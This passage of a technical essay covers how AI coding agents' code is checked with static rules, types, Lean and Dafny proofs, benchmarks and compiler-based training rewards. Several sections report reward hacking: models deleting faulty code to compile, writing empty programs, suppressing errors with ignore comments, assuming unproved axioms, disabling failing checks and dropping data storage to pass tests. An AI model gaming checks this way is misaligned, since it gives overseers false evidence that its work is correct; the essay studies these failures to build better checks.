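A second pattern could flag every call of the form `helpers.parsePrice(...)`, including call 5, which the type checker does not flag. But rules like these match only the code's syntax. The first pattern misses `toAmount(text) ?? 0` because of the alias, and also code that stores the result in a variable and adds `?? 0` on the next line. A rule that catches those cases has to follow values through the program, which requires a more powerful analyser, such as CodeQL, and much more work.

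#### A type with a condition

The call `parsePrice("-$4.50")` returns −4.5, so the shop would owe the customer money. Neither the `Price` type nor the rule prevents this. A refinement type does, because it adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. TypeScript has no refinement types, but Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, does:

```dafny
type Cents = n: int | 0 <= n

method Subtract(price: Cents, discount: Cents) returns (total: Cents)
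{
  total := price - discount;  // rejected: the result could be negative
}
```

Dafny sends the condition to an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for a proof. Verification succeeds if the programmer adds `requires discount <= price`, but then Dafny also has to prove this precondition at every call.

The solver can't always find a proof by itself. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists the hints that programmers then have to write, such as loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a loop. Most developers have never learned the logic behind these hints.

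#### A full proof

None of these checks whether the amount is right, and `parsePrice` still turns "$1,200.00" into 1. Suppose the shop also has a function `formatPrice` that turns 120,000 cents into "$1,200.00", and someone rewrites both functions in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. The team can then state this property:

```lean
theorem parse_format (cents : Nat) :
    parsePrice (formatPrice cents) = some cents
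```

Printing any whole number of cents and parsing the result must give back the same number. A test can check this for some amounts, while a proof covers all of them. The proof is much longer than the statement of the property because it must handle every digit, comma and decimal point.

Before AI, proofs were rare because they took so much work. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

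### Whether models can write the rules

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can write analysis rules. Its 300 tasks come from known security vulnerabilities in 167 open-source projects. The agent receives the patch that fixed the vulnerability, the code before and after it, an analyser with documentation, and examples of other rules. It has 50 minutes to write a rule that finds this kind of vulnerability. For C and C++ it extends the Clang Static Analyzer, and for Java, Python, JavaScript and Go it writes CodeQL queries.

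The rule must build, report the fault in the old version, and not report it in the fixed version. In a wider scan of the project, at most a quarter of the sampled warnings can be false. A language model also judges whether the rule captures the cause of the fault and whether the agent worked carefully.

The researchers ran seven models in three coding agents, with three runs of every task:

| Result | Average over the 21 combinations |
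|---|---|
| The rule builds | 78.3% |
| The rule distinguishes the old version from the fixed one | 73.7% |
| The rule passes every check | 32.3% |

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenCode, reached 45.3%. Most failed attempts produced a rule that found the original fault but fell short in another way. In a sample of 4,360 failures, 25% ran out of budget, 23% followed a poor process, 21% misrepresented the fault and 16% gave too many false warnings. Only 3% produced no rule, an invalid rule or one that didn't compile. Some agents planned to follow the possible paths through the program but then wrote a rule that only matched syntax, the same weakness as the ast-grep rule above.

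A team could probably use more of these rules than the score suggests, because an agent can fail for not following the required process or not finishing normally, even if its rule works. Without those two requirements, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in OpenCode rises from 39.7% to 48.7%. But the benchmark leaves out every fault for which the researchers couldn't get a passing rule in three attempts, with a person revising the prompt after each failure.

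The materials and feedback seem to matter more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 8.3% without the documentation and examples, and 13.3% when it couldn't see the results of compiling and running its rule. The conditions of these runs differed somewhat, but that probably doesn't explain such large drops. A team that wants an agent to write rules should give it some existing ones, along with faulty and corrected code to test each new rule on.

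### A type checker written entirely with AI

Building a type checker is a much bigger job than writing a single rule. In *AI-assisted programming for spmd_types*, the developer Edward Yang (ezyang) describes building one without writing any of the code by hand. The type checker is for distributed PyTorch programs, which spread machine learning work over many processors.

The model had a lot of help from Yang, who wrote the first draft of the design document by hand before any code existed and knows the field well enough to have written the whole program alone. Yang also reads every line the model produces and questions anything surprising. This reading is the slowest part of the work. Other people who used AI on the same project got different results in how much code they produced and how many rounds of review it needed.

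The project is unfinished, and Yang gives no figures on how many faults the checker finds or misses. The project is good evidence that an expert can design a checker and have a model write it. A team without such an expert would struggle to notice if its new checker accepted faulty programs.

### Programs that come with proofs

Proofs suit language models because a failed attempt does little harm. The proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects this to make proofs so cheap that AI can prove its code correct instead of having people review it.

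Models have become good at the easier parts of verification, such as restoring missing hints in Dafny programs so that the verifier accepts them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on DafnyBench, which tests this task, was about 68% in the original study and about 89% in a later one.

#### Small projects

Writing the program and its proof together is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this task with 43 Lean projects adapted from real repositories. The agent receives the data types, the function signatures and the specifications, which are precise statements of what the code must do. In a small banking example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The agent has 90 minutes to write all the functions and prove that they meet every specification.

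GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting completed 27 of the 43 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Ten projects were too hard for every agent, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for the proofs.

GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications. Those it couldn't prove often depended on facts about several parts of the project, and to prove those facts, the agent first had to build a library of smaller results. The grader bans tricks such as assuming an unproved statement as an axiom, and it rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications as cheating.

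GPT-5.5 wrote short programs, with a median of 65 lines of code, while the original repositories averaged about 2,900 lines. Its proofs had a median length of 1,077 lines.

#### An operating system and 123 libraries

With more time and expert guidance, agents have verified much larger programs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers designed the overall approach and were heavily involved in the specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper.

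One of their theorems guarantees that if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print to the screen only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. It doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, so the researchers also ran the system to check whether it does. The proof also doesn't rule out one program reading another's data.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They build on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random input to try to make it crash. Each proof covers all inputs up to a size limit, rather than only the ones a fuzz test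 tries.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that this guarantee covers 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, on a model of one kind of processor and operating system. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, but not wrong results, so a version of `parsePrice` that always returned zero would pass.

Google DeepMind's agents have proved deeper properties, verifying the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the proofs, which take up over three million lines of Lean. They cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

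Agents can also choose what to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) presents an automated workflow that studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves them with almost no human work. The workflow produced over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But the number of theorems doesn't measure how much of the important behaviour they cover.

### When the specification is wrong

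A proof shows only that code meets its specification. The theorem `parse_format`, for example, covers only text that `formatPrice` can produce. If `parsePrice` returned zero for all other text, the theorem would still be true and customers would still get goods for free.

#### Verified programs with nothing to verify

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier team's method for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 and the HumanEval exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. For these, the verifier had proved little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% linked the proof to a condition defined in the specification. The example in the prompt also had no postcondition, which probably explains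 most of the missing ones.

A postcondition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should find the largest number in a list, with a postcondition that requires only a result of zero or more. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their system rejects any proof that doesn't refer to a named condition, yet 11% of its verified programs on one set of Rust exercises and 15% on another failed hidden tests.

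#### Specifications for real issues

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They then measured how many issues Claude Opus 4.8 resolved with different kinds of help. The ranges cover three verifiers:

| What the agent received | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Only the issue | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
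| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped a lot, but one the agent wrote itself didn't help. The researchers audited specifications that the model had written from the issue alone, and 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was leaving out some of the behaviour the issue required.

One of the correct specifications covers a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which cut off part of a chart because it calculated the chart's limits from too few points. The specification requires every point to lie within the limits and each limit to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a fix that made every chart enormous would count as correct.

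With a specification in structured English and no verifier, the agent resolved 97.8% of the issues, so the gain from a correct specification doesn't come mainly from the proof. The agent seems to have benefited mostly from knowing exactly what the maintainers wanted. But the researchers wrote the specifications while consulting the official fix, which a team facing a new issue wouldn't have.

Formal specifications did better under stricter checks. When auditors searched for inputs on which the patch and the official fix behaved differently, the score for the English specifications fell to 80.0%. With the formal specifications, 93.6% to 95.0% of patches passed the tests and came with a matching verified implementation. The two checks differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

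#### Faults outside the proof

A proof also relies on software that it doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz testing a verified version of the compression library zlib found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean's proof checking and recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In SWE-Proof, the verifiers check a version of the fix in a language they support, and tests and AI judges assess whether the real Python patch does the same thing.

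#### Using the old program as the specification

An agent that translates, speeds up or reorganizes a program doesn't need a new specification, because the new version should behave like the old one. Theorem's *lf-lean* uses this to generate specifications automatically for code translated from Rocq to Lean.

Such a specification would have caught a fault that Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*. An agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed all its tests. But this method doesn't work for the change to `parsePrice`, because the new version is supposed to behave differently.

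Trying to prove code correct is useful even with an imperfect specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) cite a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 described part of Anthropic's agent software in Lean and produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not yet a way to establish that code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

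### An agent inside the type system

A more radical proposal from 2026 is to stop treating the agent and the program as separate. The agent would operate inside the type system of the language it writes, and could edit that language.

Under this proposal, every typed part of a program, such as a function, has a permanent tag. The agent changes a function by using its tag instead of a file name and line numbers, and the type checker checks the new version immediately. To find code, the agent sends a query to the top of the program. Each part passes the query to the smaller parts inside it, and the results are passed back up.

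The argument for letting the agent edit the language is that existing languages suit people better than they suit models. For example, many languages put imports at the top of a file, so a model has to write them before it knows what the code will need. The agent could move them to the end. It could also use one set of types for a web page and its server, so that changing one would cause type errors in the other. In the shop, it could ban `any` to expose call 5, or build the rule against default prices into the language.

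The prototype took a few hours of AI-assisted work and handles only a small fragment of HTML. The agent works inside the type system but can't yet edit the language. There are no benchmark results, so the claims about better editing and searching remain untested.

The most serious objection is that a check loses much of its value if the agent can change it. Coding agents already switch off checks that their code fails, and an agent that controlled the language could remove the rule itself. To prevent this, the proposal would require the agent to prove that each change to the language preserves safety. Someone would still have to define safety, and that definition could be as incomplete as any other specification.

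Models would also probably make more compile errors in the agent's new language, as they already do in less familiar languages, because they have seen vast amounts of Python and TypeScript in training but would have seen no code in the new language. Each change to the language could also break existing code, and the program's maintainers would have to learn the new rules.

Teams can get many of the benefits without a new language. CODESTRUCT lets an agent edit a function by name, and a team can add custom rules to the language it already uses. Agents probably don't need a new way to search either, since current ones do well with plain text search.

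## Training models on compiler and language server signals

Agents with a language server still mostly search text, and written instructions only partly change that. Training might work better because it changes the model itself. Two methods are common. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded runs, often those of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

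A compiler or type checker can supply part of that score. But the model may learn to do whatever raises the score, and deleting code is often the easiest way to remove an error.

### Teaching a model to use a language server

Developers can define their own tools, so a model has usually never seen a particular tool before. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) note in *One Tool Is Enough* that even the strongest models often call new tools in the wrong format. Their agent, RepoNavigator, names the functions that need changing to resolve a GitHub issue, using a single tool that gets a symbol's definition from a language server. In training, half the reward was for naming the right functions and half for the share of tool calls that worked.

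Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 score on SWE-bench Verified from 16 to 27 out of 100, and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 27 to 34. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44 with the same tool and no special training, so a better model helped more than training did. The trained 7-billion-parameter model found only 27% of the functions that needed changing. RepoSearcher, an agent of the same size trained with several search tools, found 63%, though it listed many more wrong functions.

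*SWE-Master* trains a model for the whole job of fixing an issue, and the model learns to use a language server by imitation. The team started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on about 60,000 examples raised this to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning, with the projects' tests as the reward, raised it to 61.4%. The team then added the language server. They ran two other models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, on issues with the server's tools and kept the runs that solved the issue and used the tools correctly. They mixed these runs with the earlier training data and fine-tuned the model again.

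| Average per task | Before, without the server | After, with the server |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| Input tokens | 5.55 million | 4.23 million |
| Output tokens | 32,500 | 27,200 |
| Turns | 111.2 | 91.7 |

The agent solved two fewer tasks out of 500, which is no real change, and used 24% fewer input tokens and 18% fewer turns. The team acknowledges that the extra training accounts for some of the savings, and it may account for most of them. Without any language server, the model averaged 94 turns before reinforcement learning, which then taught it to work longer and test more. Another round of imitation alone could have brought it back to about 92 turns.

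The same tools had smaller effects on two stronger models that got no extra training. MiniMax-M2.1 went from 68.4% to 70.4% of tasks solved and from 82 turns to 77. GLM-4.7 went from 66.2% to 67.6% and from 97 turns to 94. The gains of ten and seven solved tasks could be due to chance.

### Rewards at the end and after each step

In the reinforcement learning stage, SWE-Master got one reward per attempt, 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. Like most of the systems in this section, it used a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and the standard version compares the reward R of each attempt with the others in its group:

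```text
advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group
```

Training then makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A reward that comes only at the end is easy to trust but contains little information. Suppose an agent repairs three of the four calls to `parsePrice` and misses the fourth. If the tests cover that call, the agent gets a reward of 0, the same as an agent that never opened `cart.ts`. If all the attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When an attempt succeeds, its useless steps get as much credit as its useful ones.

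The end reward can even miss a successful fix. Early in SWE-Master's reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts hit a limit on time, turns or tokens before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing more tests. In about 24% of these attempts, the agent had already fixed the issue. SWE-Master then began submitting the unfinished work automatically and giving half the reward if it passed.

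A process reward is given after each step. Diagnostics work well as process rewards because a checker can check the code after any edit, even one that leaves the program unable to run.

Researchers have used such signals since at least 2022. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) summarizes the early systems. CodeRL trained a second network to predict whether a program was correct, which gave the code-generating network more frequent feedback. CompCoder and PPOCoder applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to small code models. RLTF also used the location of each error to concentrate training on the faulty part of the program. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a later method that automatically labels each line of code by compiling altered versions of it, then trains a model on the labels to score code line by line.

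*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever tests are available. The systems it describes add feedback on intermediate steps but still base the reward on the final tests.

### Zhang's reward for each tool call

The proposal by Zhang, whose Lanser-CLI connects agents to language servers, dates from 2025, with a revision in May 2026. It applies the idea to an agent that works through a whole project. After every tool call, the software records four numbers:

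- D, the number of diagnostics in the part of the project under analysis
- S, from 0 to 1, how ready a proposed edit is to be applied safely
- A, from 0 to 1, how confident the tool is that it has found the symbol the agent meant
- E, which is 1 if the tool call failed, for example because the symbol was ambiguous, and otherwise 0

The first three make up the potential Φ, a single number for how good the current state is. The reward is the change in potential, minus a penalty for a failed call:

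```text
Φ = −w_D × D + w_S × S + w_A × A
reward = γ × Φ(after) − Φ(before) − w_E × E
```

The weights w set how much each part matters. A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Zhang's examples use γ = 1, which means no discount.

In the paper's main example, an agent previews renaming `load_data` to `read_data`:

| Part | Before | After | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
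| Diagnostics | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Failed call | – | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | | | **1.924** |

In a second example, the edit conflicts with other changes and nothing improves, so the reward is −0.5.

The software credits a change in diagnostics only if the counts before and after cover the same part of the project. Otherwise, an agent could earn a reward by checking fewer files. The software also stores each tool response in a standard form, so anyone can recompute the rewards later without running the language server again.

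These safeguards don't prevent false repairs. In an example that is not from Zhang's paper, an agent faces five type errors and puts an ignore comment above each. The error count falls from 5 to 0 and nothing else changes, so with the same weights the reward is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, more than the agent in the paper's example earned for its rename.

The paper defines the reward and proves some of its properties but reports no training run, so it provides no evidence that the reward makes agents better.

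#### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Zhang presents the reward as shaping, an addition to the reward for finishing the task. The formula follows a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. They proved that adding a reward of the form γ × Φ(after) − Φ(before) doesn't change which behaviour is best. The added reward can help the learner find that behaviour sooner.

The reason is that the rewards cancel out along the way. With γ = 1, each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, which leaves only the first and the last:

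```text
(Φ1 − Φ0) + (Φ2 − Φ1) + ... + (Φn − Φn−1) = Φn − Φ0
```

This helps with changes like the one to `parsePrice`. The new return type causes four errors, so the agent loses 4 × 0.5 = 2 points for that edit. Each repair adds back 0.5, so the total is zero once all four errors are fixed. The agent loses nothing overall by making a necessary edit that temporarily breaks the code, and it can't gain points by repeatedly adding and removing the same error.

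For tasks that end, the guarantee also requires every attempt to finish at the same potential. The usual method is to set the potential to zero after the last step, so that shaping adds the same total to every attempt at a task. Zhang's formula has no such step, so an agent that hides five errors keeps its 2.5 points. If passing the tests is worth 1 point, an agent that hides the errors and fails the tests gets 2.5 points, more than the 1 point it would get for solving the task and leaving five old, unrelated errors alone.

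Setting the final potential to zero fixes this, but it limits how a team can use the reward. Standard GRPO compares only the total rewards of whole attempts, and shaping would add the same amount to each total. Shaping would have an effect only if the training method gave credit to individual steps.

Even a perfect guarantee protects only what the task reward measures. If no test uses an unreadable price, `parsePrice(text)!` passes the tests and earns the same task reward as a real repair, and shaping leaves the two equal. The task reward has to penalize such tricks, through tests that reach the affected code or a rule that fails any attempt with new ignore comments.

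#### How the tool-error penalty weakens it

The penalty for failed calls isn't a difference between two potentials, so nothing later cancels it. Zhang acknowledges that the penalty may change which behaviour is best.

If the penalty is 0.5 per failed call and the task reward is 1, the two sum to zero for an agent that solves the task after two failed calls, as they do for an agent that does nothing. A language server call can fail because a name is ambiguous, whereas a text search for the same name returns more lines. The penalty could therefore teach an agent to avoid the language server, the habit that training was meant to break. A smaller penalty would reduce this risk.

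### Compiler rewards with and without tests

No experiment has yet tested Zhang's full reward, but several from 2025 and 2026 measure the effect of a compiler or checker separately from other rewards. They use small models and mostly single-file programs.

#### Rewarding compilation alone

In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to repair C++ code that doesn't compile. A larger language model judged whether each repair fixed the error and preserved the code's intended behavior.

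| Reward | Repairs that compile | Genuine repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Compilation only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Judge's approval, with a bonus for compiling | 81.9% | 70.8% |

When training rewarded only compilation, the model learned to delete the faulty code, and deletions made up 96% of its successes. The figures for genuine repairs are approximate because the judge agreed with human experts only about as well as the experts agreed with one another, with an F1 of about 0.6. This imprecision can't explain the fall in genuine repairs from 49.9% to 0.9%.

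#### Adding a type checker to the tests

The closest test of type-checker rewards is by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained models on Python programming problems with three rewards: the share of tests passed, a clean result from the type checker MyPy, and a combination of the two. These are the results on 519 new problems:

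| Reward | 0.5B model: passed the tests | 0.5B: passed MyPy | 7B model: passed the tests | 7B: passed MyPy | 7B: passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

For the larger model, adding a MyPy reward to the test reward greatly increased the share of programs without type errors but didn't increase the share that were correct. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, passing the tests on 56.1% of problems when trained with the test reward alone and 55.5% when trained with both. Only the smallest model solved more problems with both rewards.

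The rise in clean programs is also less impressive than it looks, because the study's MyPy settings count a missing type annotation as a fault. A model can therefore improve a lot just by writing annotations, without making fewer type mistakes. The annotations still have some value to a team that maintains the code.

With MyPy as the only reward, the smallest model nearly stopped solving problems. Yao and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this in early experiments with a reward for secure code. Their model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, and so had no security faults.

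#### Pylint instead of tests

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) are more positive about static checks in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard Python problems. The models included DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which are diffusion models that refine a whole program in stages instead of writing it from left to right. The rewards included the share of tests passed and the score from Pylint, which checks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and poor style.

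| Model | HumanEval: no training | Pylint | Tests | LiveCodeBench: no training | Pylint | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 29.7% | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 33.4% | 33.7% | 33.6% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% | 13.4% | 15.5% | 12.3% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% | 17.4% | 18.9% | 19.9% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that Pylint was the better reward for three of the four models. But for Seed-Coder, the difference on HumanEval is one problem out of 164, and all the runs used the same random seed. The hard problems also put tests at a disadvantage, because most attempts fail and give the model little to learn from.

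Pylint's clearest advantage is speed. For the two ordinary models, training with tests took about twice as long as training with the simplest rewards, while static checks added almost no time.

In the same study, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 88.4% on HumanEval and 30.7% on LiveCodeBench when trained with a reward that combined tests, syntax and output format. Adding Pylint to the reward changed the scores to 87.2% and 30.8%. As with MyPy, the checker did little to improve correctness once the reward included tests.

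#### Penalizing the lines with errors

Diagnostics give the location of a fault, which a test result lacks. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses these locations to train models that write small web apps with the JavaScript library React. The method lowers the reward for tokens on a line with an error and, by less, for tokens up to three lines away. The paper compares it with standard GRPO, which had the same overall rewards but no penalties for particular lines.

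With the penalties, over 80% of the apps compiled by step 40 of training. Standard GRPO came close to that only around step 90. This is good evidence that locations speed up learning, though each setup ran only once and some of the penalties came from a language model that picked out the worst lines.

Yang and colleagues also tried using only the compiler and a linter, a tool that checks for common mistakes and poor style. About 74% of the apps then compiled, but many showed a blank page. The model had learned to write a simple outline that passed both checks and to fill the rest with repeated or meaningless text. Adding a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the task fixed this.

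The paper's rewards don't have the form that potential-based shaping requires, so it recommends keeping the penalties small compared with the overall reward. Small penalties prevent a failed program from scoring higher than a successful one just by having fewer flagged lines.

The method would need changes for a project with many files. When an agent gives `parsePrice` its new return type, the errors appear at four calls in other files. The model didn't write those calls in this attempt, so the method has no tokens to penalize there, and the line that caused the errors gets no penalty.

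## Deciding whether a change can be merged without human review

A change becomes part of a project when someone merges it into the main code, and in most teams another person reads it first. Agents can write code faster than people can read it, so some developers want to let an agent merge its own work once the automatic checks pass. Their argument has four premises:

1. Agents fail on large codebases because they lack facts about the whole program.
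2. Static analysers have those facts.
3. Agents use the facts when their tools offer them.
4. The mistakes that remain are rare, or other checks catch them.

These premises are nearly true for a rename in typed code. For a change like the one to `parsePrice`, which alters what the shop does, the last premise is false no matter how good the analysis is.

### Why current agents fail

We would expect an agent that lacks facts about a program to fail mostly by working in the wrong place, and weaker models do. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that Nemotron-3 30B, a small open model, did not find the right file in over half of its failed runs. When the 550-billion-parameter version failed, it usually reached the right lines but wrote a wrong fix.

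*Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5. These are the stages at which 158 runs on SWE-bench Verified failed, using the agent OpenHands:

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The search missed the relevant code | 11.4% |
| The agent found the code but didn't read it | 3.2% |
| The agent read the code but edited elsewhere | 17.7% |
| The agent edited the right code badly | 67.7% |

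The last row probably includes some failures caused by missing facts. A run counts as a bad edit if the agent reached at least half of the code it needed to edit, so an agent that repaired three of the shop's four typed calls would be counted there. SWE-bench Verified also makes searching easy, because its issues often name the function at fault. On PolyBench, which covers several languages, failed searches were SWE-agent's most common problem, accounting for 47% of failures.

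*BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software written in the specialized language AL. GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 176 of 505 attempts to fix bugs. In 29.5% of the failures it edited none of the right files, in 44.3% it edited the right region but wrote the wrong fix, and in only 5.7% the code failed to build. Missing facts therefore seem to explain a minority of strong models' failures in well-known Python projects, and a larger share in unfamiliar code.

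#### The right file and the wrong fix

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 12 issues that none had solved, although each needed at most ten changed lines in one file. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases. In ten of the 12, it failed because it misjudged where to make the change or how broad it should be.

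One of these issues concerns Matplotlib on high-resolution screens. The library doubles a chart's resolution for display and keeps the original value separately. Saving a chart stored the doubled value, so each save and reload doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The official three-line fix saves the original value instead. The agent diagnosed the doubling but tried to prevent it in four files that handle display. A list of callers wouldn't have shown which approach was right.

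Some of the 12 issues may be faults in the benchmark. OpenAI warns that tests written for one fix can reject other valid ones. Current models may also solve several of these issues, since the newest model in the comparison was Claude Opus 4.5.

#### Forgotten requirements and hidden mistakes

Longer sessions add failures that an analyser can't catch, such as forgetting a requirement the user gave earlier. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals requirements over several turns. When a model labelled the causes of failure in 287 runs, coding bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings made up another 14%.

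Early mistakes can also stay hidden. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but in half, no outward sign of trouble appeared until about step 16. Most of these errors came from a mistaken belief about the task or its environment. Running the checker after every edit could expose some of them sooner, but only if the mistaken belief leads to code the checker rejects.

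### What static analysis misses

A static analyser has many facts that an agent needs, but real programs contain links that don't appear in the code it reads. In the shop, the configuration file pairs the price column with the string "parsePrice". A page could use that string to pick the function:

```ts
// src/table.ts
import columns from "../config/columns.json";
export function readCell(helpers: any, text: string) {
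  return helpers[columns.price](text);  // calls parsePrice
}
```

This is a form of reflection, in which a program looks up its own parts by name while it runs. The type checker identifies `columns.price` as a string, but `helpers` is `any`, so the checker can't connect the call to `parsePrice`.

The boundary between two programs causes a similar gap. Suppose the agent lets `readLimit` return `null` and the shop's server sends the result to a phone app. The app is a separate program with its own declaration of what it expects:

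```ts
const { limit } = (await response.json()) as { limit: number };
```

Both programs pass their type checks, and the app still receives `null`. These are the main blind spots, with checks that could cover them:

| Blind spot | Example in the shop | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The code joins "parse" and "Price" to form the function's name | Record the calls made in tests and in production |
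| A call chosen at run time | The shop keeps its parsers in a list and calls each in turn | Run the code with every parser in the list |
| Configuration | `columns.json` names the function | Search the text, and load every configuration file in a test |
| Generated code | A build tool later writes a file that calls `parsePrice` | Generate the file before running the type checker |
| Another service | The phone app expects a number | Test both programs against one shared description of the data |
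| Database | A column forbids `null`, but the code now tries to store it | Test against a copy of the real database structure |

#### How many calls the analysers find

Researchers measure an analyser's recall by comparing its call graph with calls they recorded while a program ran, or with a graph that people built by hand. The table combines results that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, collected with those of *DyPyBench* (2024) and of *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023), which introduced the analyser JARVIS:

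| Programs and analyser | Compared with | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 31 Java programs | Recorded calls | 88.4% (median) |
| Android apps | Methods that ran | 39% |
| Python, PyCG | Graphs built by hand | About 70% |
| 39 Python projects, PyCG | Recorded calls | 49% |
| Python, JARVIS | Recorded calls and manual inspection | 82%, or 66% along call chains from the program's entry points |

The 49% figure understates how useful PyCG is for planning an edit. Of the functions missing from its graphs, 59% are methods of Python's built-in types, such as the one that strips spaces from a string, and calls to those don't need updating when a project's own function changes. Another 12% or so are the same function under a different name. But results on small tests overstate how well PyCG does on real projects. *PyCG* (2021) reports that the tool's graphs included every call in 103 of 112 short test programs.

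An analyser with high recall may still miss at least one call when a change affects many call sites. If it finds each call with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the probability that it finds all of 20 calls is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real misses tend to cluster around the same few constructs, so complete lists are probably more common than that, but a team can't tell from a list whether it is complete.

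#### A missing link can hide most of a program

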